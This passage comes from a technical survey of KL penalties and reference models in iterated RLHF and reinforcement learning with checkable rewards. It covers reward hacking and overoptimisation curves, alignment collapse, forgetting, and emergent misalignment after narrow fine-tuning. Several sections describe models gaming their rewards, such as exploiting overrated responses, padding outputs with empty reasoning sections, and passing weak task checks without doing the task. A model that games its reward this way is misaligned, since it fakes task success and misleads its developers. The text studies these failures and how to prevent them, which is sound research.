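Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the latest 1,000 preference pairs, on all the pairs collected so far (4,000 by the fourth round), or on 1,000 pairs sampled from across all the rounds so far. In each case, they used only the newest reward model and restarted the policy from the SFT model.

Keeping all the data gave the highest gold reward, especially at KLs between 50 and 200. Sampling did slightly better than using the latest set. Including each prompt only once in the sample helped a little at KLs between 100 and 250.

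The sample had a quarter as many pairs as the full collection, with the same mixture of old and new. Since training on it worked only slightly better than training on the latest set, most of the benefit of keeping everything probably came from having more labels, not from the old labels in particular. A fourth round with 4,000 new pairs would test this directly. This comparison is less precise than the others because the version with only the latest data had four seeds.

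Old labels can still be useful in a way that new ones can't. For example, in the earlier case with β = 1, response C is a fluent falsehood with a true reward of −2.

1. The first reward model wrongly scores C at 8, so the policy produces it 99.5% of the time.
2. Labellers reject C, and the second reward model scores it at −2. The new policy produces it 0.8% of the time.
3. The third set of labels therefore contains almost no examples of C. A reward model trained only on that set may score it at 8 again.

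Training the reward model on all the labels would preserve the second round's evidence against C. This takes more compute with every round, though reward model training is usually a small part of the total.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after rescaling both to mean 0 and variance 1. In the final round, the reward model trained on only the latest data matched the gold distribution closely, even though it led to a lower gold reward than the one trained on all the data. This is possible because the comparison ignores which response received which score. For example, if the gold scores are symmetric around zero, a reward model that flips the sign of every score has the same distribution but ranks every pair wrongly.

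### Combining reward models

A developer can keep the old reward models instead of the old data. The policy can then maximise their average score, or the lowest score that any of them gives, which is called worst-case optimisation. The developer can also average the models' weights into one new reward model. The policy update then takes no more memory or computation than it would with a single model, whereas the other two methods run every reward model on every response.

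In the third round of the example, the three reward models score C at 8, −2 and 8. If they agree about A and B, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Reward in round 3 | Score for C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 8 | 99.5% |
| Average score | 4.67 | 87.0% |
| Lowest score | −2 | 0.8% |

Using the lowest score gives full protection here, because one reward model was trained on the evidence against C. But it also preserves every mistake that makes a score too low. If C is an excellent response with a true reward of 2, and the first model scored it at −1 while the later ones were right, the policy would produce C only 2% of the time with the lowest score, compared with 15% with the average score and 32% with the correct one.

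Worst-case optimisation also needs the reward models' scores to be comparable. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't set a zero point, so one reward model's scores for a prompt might all be 5 points higher than another's, and the higher-scoring model would then rarely give the lowest score. This offset does no harm when the scores are averaged.

With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods performed nearly as well as keeping all the data. Their results were similar up to a KL of about 50. Averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone, and averaging the weights made a difference only at intermediate KLs. With 160 million parameters, the methods that used the average or worst-case score improved the most, and by the fourth round their results approached those from keeping all the data.

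*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in a single round. According to Wolf and colleagues, averaging the scores also helped little in that setting. The later study combined reward models trained on responses from different policies, so each model was reliable on a different set of responses. Averaging therefore mixes one model's reliable score with less reliable scores from the others. Larger reward models are probably more accurate on responses unlike those they were trained on, which would explain why they benefited more from being combined.

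Reference resets also average the rewards from every round, but they weaken the penalty with each round. If a developer instead averages the rewards directly and keeps the SFT model as the reference, the penalty strength stays at β.

### Where the next policy starts

The starting weights act as an anchor because a limited number of small updates can move a policy only so far. Anthropic's 2022 work restarted the policy from the same initial model in each round, so everything learned in earlier rounds reached the new policy through the reward model. Wolf and colleagues compared this with continuing from the last policy and with starting from a point between the last policy's starting and final weights.

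Let $\theta_k$ be the starting weights in round $k$, and $v_k$ the change in the weights during that round. Interpolation sets

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k + \eta\,(\theta_k + v_k) = \theta_k + \eta\,v_k,$$

where η is between 0 and 1. With η at 1, training continues from the last policy. With η at 0.5 and the same change $v$ in every round, the fourth round starts $1.5v$ from the SFT model, compared with $3v$ for the last policy. Interpolation therefore slows the drift but doesn't cap it.

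Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. With sampled preference data, policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved in every round on the same kind of data, so the data was not the cause. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had lowered the policy's entropy, leaving too little variety in its responses for it to find better ones.

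Interpolation improved steadily on average but could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised badly. The larger reward model helped it a lot, but it did not outperform restarting from the SFT model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might with more rounds, because restarting limits how much the policy can improve. A developer who wants to continue from earlier policies would also have to stop each round before the policy overoptimises.

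The experiment is limited as evidence about anchoring because its KL coefficient was only 0.0001. At a KL of 200, the penalty lowered the reward by 0.02 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 50.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The results therefore describe training with almost no penalty, and a stronger one might have prevented much of the damage from continuing with the last policy.

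A policy that started from interpolated weights also had those weights as its reference, so the comparison changed the starting point and the reference model together. With such a weak penalty, the change of reference can hardly have mattered, and the starting point probably explains the results. But a developer with β at 0.05 can't use these results to decide whether to keep the SFT model as the reference when continuing from the last policy. That would require varying the starting point and the reference separately at a larger β.

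The weak penalty also matters for whether repeated rounds converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem on models whose predictions change their own future data. It guarantees steady convergence if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. They note that PPO generally violates the last condition. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence here.

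A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how β affects the condition on the policy. If no score changes by more than ε, no response's probability under the optimal KL-penalised policy changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. For ε = 0.01, that factor is about 1.5 when β is 0.05, but $e^{200}$ when β is 0.0001, which is too large to limit the policy in practice.

### Why training on checkable answers often drops the penalty

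When a program can check an answer, reinforcement learning doesn't need a learned reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. It uses a checker because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. It also removes the KL penalty, arguing that RLHF is meant to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from it.

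In theory, a moderate penalty would hardly reduce accuracy. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{2/\beta}$ and leaves the relative proportions of correct responses unchanged. With β at 0.1, a model that solved a problem once in a million attempts would then solve it 99.8% of the time.

Real training can't make such a precise change, because every update to the weights affects many tokens. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token over a solution of 10,000 tokens, the KL is 100. With β at 0.02, a penalty on the whole response would subtract 2 points, as much as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The case for removing the penalty is therefore much stronger for long reasoning than for short replies.

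*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cost of removing the penalty. With β at zero, the objective no longer depends on the initial model, which can lead to forgetting. Suppose a model has two correct solutions to a problem, one clearly written and the other a muddle of several languages. Without a penalty, both are equally good under the objective, and which one becomes more likely during training depends on chance. With any positive β, however small, the exact optimum preserves their relative probabilities under the initial model.

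Preference training usually keeps a penalty because its reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Lambert likewise says that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation, so the KL penalty plays a smaller role there. As an example of the fixed coefficients now in use, he cites 0.05 in open-instruct, a public training library. But Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient 500 times smaller in their experiment, so a KL term in preference training doesn't always restrain the policy.

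### What developers reported in 2026

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model for coding and agentic tasks, describes a different safeguard at each stage of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Source of reward | What restrains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Right-or-wrong judgements | Limits relative to the sampling policy |
| Agentic tasks | Checkable software, terminal and search tasks | Limits relative to the sampling policy |
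| General | Rules and two kinds of reward model | Mixed rewards and human-written examples |
| Final distillation | None | Earlier checkpoints as teachers |

The developers removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The training code instead ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling software. PPO-style clipping then limits each update.

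The general stage is closest to RLHF, and in the report's account its protection comes from the rewards. Reward models that give a single score are efficient but easy to exploit, while those that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but noisier, so the developers combine both with fixed rules. They also show the model human experts' responses, because training only on model-written text leads to wordy, formulaic answers.

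A reference model returns in the last stage. Training on one goal after another had eroded earlier abilities, so the developers use the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own stage. The advantage for each token is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi},$$

which is the negative of the log-ratio with the teacher as the reference. This is the gradient coefficient of the reverse KL penalty, applied without any reward. *GLM-5* therefore removes the anchor while the model is learning a skill and pulls the model back towards several anchors afterwards. Lambert describes the report as removing the penalty outright, which is accurate for the reasoning stage but leaves out this later use of the same divergence.

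Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no KL penalty or reference model. His own team made the same choice in *Tmax* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero in the final recipe.

In tasks with many steps, the policy being trained can differ from the one that generated the samples, either because the samples are old or because the training and sampling software compute slightly different probabilities. Lambert argues that this gap now causes more trouble than drift from the initial model. In the terminal experiments, instability was absent in tasks of fewer than five turns and grew once tasks took more than ten.

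*Tmax* handles the gap by ignoring tokens whose probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two policies. This excludes a token that goes from 0.50 to 0.65 but keeps one that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001, a tenfold increase. A limit on the ratio that allowed changes of up to a factor of two would keep the first token and exclude the second.

Its developers also found that a checkable reward can be poor. A language model classified 76.4% of their 14,601 automatically generated tasks as having checks so weak that a model could pass without finishing the task, and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. They had a language model repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 59.8% when trained on the original set. The developers think the repairs left fewer shortcuts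 to learn. A better check stops rewarding such shortcuts, which a KL penalty can only discourage.

### Results that favour keeping a small penalty

Other experiments with checkable answers went badly without a penalty.

| Work | Task | Without the penalty | Penalty that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APO* (2025) | Reasoning about images and text | Faster gains, then a decline | Penalty towards the initial model |
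| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) | Spatial reasoning from video | Training often collapsed | β = 0.0001 |
| *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) | Tasks with a reward only at the end | Errors increased during training | β = 0.04, towards the sampling policy |
| *ReToolSQL* (2026) | Writing database queries | Entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off | β falling from 0.005 to zero |

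*APO* gives the clearest evidence for anchoring to the initial model. The version without a penalty was better at reasoning for most of the run, but the version with a penalty kept improving and always did better on general benchmarks. A developer who stopped early and measured only reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was harmful.

*Target Policy Optimization* trained its models from scratch, so it had no initial model worth preserving. Its penalty instead measured the distance from the policy that had generated the latest samples. This limits the size of each update, as clipping does, and fits Lambert's view that drift from the sampling policy is the main problem.

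In *ReToolSQL*, the penalty was needed only early in training. The coefficient was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly than in the run without a penalty, and accuracy kept rising after that run had levelled off. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering β during preference training, but never to zero.

The experiments on spatial reasoning also suggest that rule-based rewards can be hacked. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the developers added a reward for length, the model padded its responses with extra empty sections. A coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to keep training from collapsing, but it didn't prevent this reward hacking.

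These results come from different models and tasks, and a collapse can have causes unrelated to the reference model. The runs in *Tmax* often collapsed after 300 steps. *Tmax* made them more stable by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling more responses per prompt and making the software that ran the tasks more reliable. Reducing noise from that software could by itself turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000. In some of the other experiments, the KL penalty may have compensated for similar faults.

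## Reward hacking, collapse and forgetting under different anchors

A penalty towards a reference model limits how far the policy moves, so it helps with failures that grow with distance from the reference, such as reward hacking within one round. It can do little about failures with other causes, such as feedback between the policy and its reward model over several rounds. The evidence on forgetting is mixed.

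### The overoptimisation curve

The standard measurements of reward hacking come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label data, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

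The proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak under the PPO formula, and at 4 times under the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

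Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That threshold isn't universal, since gold reward initially rose in Wolf and colleagues' first round with only 1,000 pairs.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward still depended only on the policy's KL, so the penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and the later reset experiments achieved a better trade-off between gold reward and KL than any fixed β.

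KL is a poor scale for comparing different methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold reward, but that peak was higher. A method with a higher gold reward at a given KL may just change the policy less in ways that don't affect the reward. PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score, and the same plot would help when comparing anchors.

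In Kwa and colleagues' account, the gold reward keeps rising when reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The gold reward fell here, so the proxies' errors probably have heavy tails or depend on quality.

Methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to these methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. The formula fit much better than a quadratic in KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Such a law would be especially useful in iterated RLHF, where the data grow every round.

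### Alignment collapse

The curve applies to a fixed reward model. In iterated RLHF, the policy also influences the next reward model, and Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training does not account for this influence.

Each update trains the policy to score higher under the latest reward model as if that model were fixed, even though developers will retrain it on the new policy's responses.

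If the reward model overrates some responses and can't learn to recognise them, the policy produces more of them. They then make up more of the training data, and the reward model is increasingly fitted to them. Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. Preference collapse can happen even with a perfect reward model.

Let θ be the policy's weights, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's weights after retraining on that policy's responses. If $J$ is the penalised objective, the chain rule gives its full gradient:

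$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary update}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

PPO follows only the first part, which holds the reward model fixed. The steering term multiplies two effects: how a change in the policy shifts the reward model's weights at the next retraining, and how that shift changes the policy's average score.

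A small example, which isn't from the paper, shows what the steering term does. In it, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −2, where B is a correct answer and C is a fluent falsehood. The reward model is too small to tell B from C. B is four times as common as C in the reference model's responses, so a squared-error fit to those responses scores both at 0.4 and A at 0. The ordinary update therefore raises the probabilities of B and C by the same factor.

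The steering term adds 0.6 to the reward for B and subtracts 2.4 from the reward for C. Producing more of B would raise their shared score at the next retraining, and producing more of C would lower it. The corrected rewards are 1 and −2, exactly the true ones. With β at 1, the policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
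| Ordinary updates, fixed reference | 0.401 | 0.479 | 0.120 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary updates, ten rounds with resets | 0.018 | 0.786 | 0.196 | 0.39 |
| With the steering term, fixed reference | 0.312 | 0.679 | 0.008 | 0.66 |

The correction is exact here because a least-squares fit makes the reward model's average score on the policy's responses equal to their average true reward. This holds for any reward model that can shift all its scores by a constant. A policy that takes retraining into account therefore maximises the true reward minus the penalty. Pairwise labels don't guarantee that the two averages are equal, although Gauthier and colleagues derive the same two-part gradient for such labels.

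Retraining in this example doesn't fix the mistake or make it worse. In a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues that used a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training first approached the best policy and then drifted away from it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

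The ordinary update lacks the steering term whether the reference is fixed, reset or averaged. The reference model enters $J$ only through the KL penalty, which doesn't contain the reward model's weights, so the penalty drops out of $\partial J/\partial\phi$. An anchor can still limit the damage. In the table, C's share stays at 0.120 with a fixed reference but reaches 0.196 with resets.

Pairwise training complicates this slightly. In the paper's version, one response in each pair comes from the reference model, so changing the reference changes the reward model's training data and therefore the size of the steering term. If the reference also depends on the policy, the full gradient gains another term, which ordinary training ignores along with the steering term.

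### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term to the objective, with a weight γ. They call this foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model, so they approximate it. For squared error, the correction to a response's reward becomes

$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\big\|^2,$$

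where $U$ is the true reward. It penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones, most strongly where a single training step would change the score a lot.

Developers don't know $U$, so the paper also offers a "lookahead" version. For single scores, it uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the method assumes the response is still overrated and lowers its reward further. But this can't separate B from C in the example, because every version of that reward model scores them equally. The lookahead version is therefore likely to be weakest when the reward model is too small, which is also when collapse is most likely.

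The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt, and training raised the probability of the one with the highest score. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base with only its last layer trainable, and a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model supplied the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions.

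| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% overstates what FPO could do in practice. That version used the preference model to choose among the eight responses, and ordinary training didn't, so some of its advantage comes from extra labels. The lookahead version is the fair comparison, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided. A two-sided test would give 0.057, and neither test accounts for differences between training runs. The experiment also didn't vary the reference model, so the claim about anchors rests on mathematics that assumes retraining has a single best solution,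 which isn't true of neural networks in general.

### When an anchor preserves mistakes

B and C kept their four-to-one ratio because they had the same score, like the clear and muddled solutions discussed earlier. A KL penalty therefore also preserves the reference model's mistakes that don't lower the reward.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a deliberately faulty answer checker. Their policy, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, had to multiply two digits from 2 to 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's accuracy was 0.441, and on average 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on the wrong one.

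When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced that share by 10.4 percentage points, and accuracy reached 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated the reduction, and accuracy was 0.821.

About two-thirds of the drop occurs because the checker accepts some wrong answers. A policy that gave only accepted answers, in the starting model's proportions, would have an accuracy of 1 − 0.128, or 0.872. The rest occurs because β = 0.3 is a strong penalty when rewards are 0 or 1, so the policy still gives some answers that the checker rejects.

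Training without a penalty did better because all the problems share the same weights. If an answer is rejected on 63 problems and accepted on one, the 63 rejections make it less likely on every problem, including the one where it is accepted. Giving each problem its own copy of the network stopped training on one problem from affecting the others.

Sharing has the opposite effect when every problem accepts the same wrong answer, because nothing then lowers that answer's probability. The wrong answer's average share ended at 16.0%, and at a higher learning rate it rose 60 percentage points from its starting value. A penalty should help in this case, because the starting model's mixture of answers is better than the one training would reach. Li and colleagues conclude that KL "is not a free defense".

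Resetting the reference doesn't solve this problem in theory, because each exact round preserves the same ratios. Mixing in a different model can change those ratios, but a better checker addresses the cause. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that each removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Removing the mistake shared by all problems gave an accuracy of 0.987, and removing the scattered mistakes gave 0.909. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

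The setting is very small, and the researchers planted the mistakes during supervised training. The learning rate also affected whether training amplified or suppressed a mistake. The numbers are little help in choosing β for a large model, but the result about equal rewards holds for the exact optimum at any model size.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

Forgetting is the loss of skills the model had before training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy on the new task.

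One experiment compared possible explanations for forgetting using a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network was fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, and then tested on how well it still recognised clothing. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of change in the weights. In experiments with language models, KL explained 71%.

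They also constructed the set of correct labels closest in KL to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that KL distance from the original network matters more than the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually stays close to the original model because it learns from responses the model already produces.

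Shenfeld and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so although this finding seems to favour one, they didn't test whether adding it helps. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to zero. Forgetting was about the same in both cases, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

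Chen and colleagues credit fresh samples from the current policy with limiting forgetting. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on another model's answers to general-knowledge questions, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points, but it didn't fall with GRPO. Supervised training on answers that the model regenerated at the start of each epoch also caused little or no forgetting. This is encouraging for iterated RLHF, because each round starts with new samples.

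This explanation has some theoretical support. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new skills as two separate peaks in a distribution and proves that the best policy under reverse KL keeps the right amount of probability on the old peak. But the proof uses a target distribution that already includes the old skill, and a reward for the new task alone may not define such a target.

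KL doesn't always predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but a correlation that was often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the general pattern.

A more basic objection is that the KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and medical questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed new learning without reducing that forgetting.

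A penalty on the old prompts comes with a proven bound on forgetting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can fall by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the forward KL from the old policy to the new one over whole responses to that task's prompts. When $K$ is 0.02, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. Once $K$ reaches 2, the bound is at least 1, which is the full range of the reward, so it no longer limits the fall.

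Developers who have kept the old prompts can apply the penalty to them directly, much as the last training stage of *GLM-5* does. For developers without the old data, Luo and colleagues propose penalising updates to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. They report less forgetting at three model sizes.

Successive rounds of RLHF often use similar prompts, so a penalty on the current prompts should protect old behaviour better than it did in this sequence of unrelated tasks. But a skill that no prompt exercises can still erode, whichever reference model the developer chooses.

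### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, using a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

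| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Although computed only on the narrow training data, the penalty cut misalignment on unrelated questions by over 90% in every case. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that distance on the new task predicts changes elsewhere. Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect is large and consistent.

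The last two columns show a cost. The penalty also made the model learn less of what the data taught, and a company that lets customers fine-tune its models would want them to learn unusual but harmless behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested three harmless tasks:

- In algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy. With the penalty, the model scored between 0% and 1%.
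- On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.
- On school mathematics with GRPO, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 87.7% with β at 0.1, and to 90.7% with no penalty. These are averages of three runs on 100 problems each, so the difference could be chance.

The complete failure on swapped operators is surprising. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million. If the code averages the loss and the penalty over tokens in the same way, the token's probability at the exact optimum with a coefficient of 0.1 would still be about 69% under reverse KL, or 91% under forward KL. The failure may therefore depend on how the code scales the penalty or how training proceeds, and a smaller coefficient might avoid it.

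Adding ordinary examples to the training data worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals. Mixing in 5% of such examples reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by 94% on average, and the model still learned every task. The model's answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty, but more coherent than with no defence.

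The penalty's protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others in which a small amount of further training without the penalty brought the misalignment back. In repeated fine-tuning, a developer would have to apply the penalty in every round and keep a reference model from before the harmful data. Resetting the reference after a bad round would anchor later training to the misaligned model.
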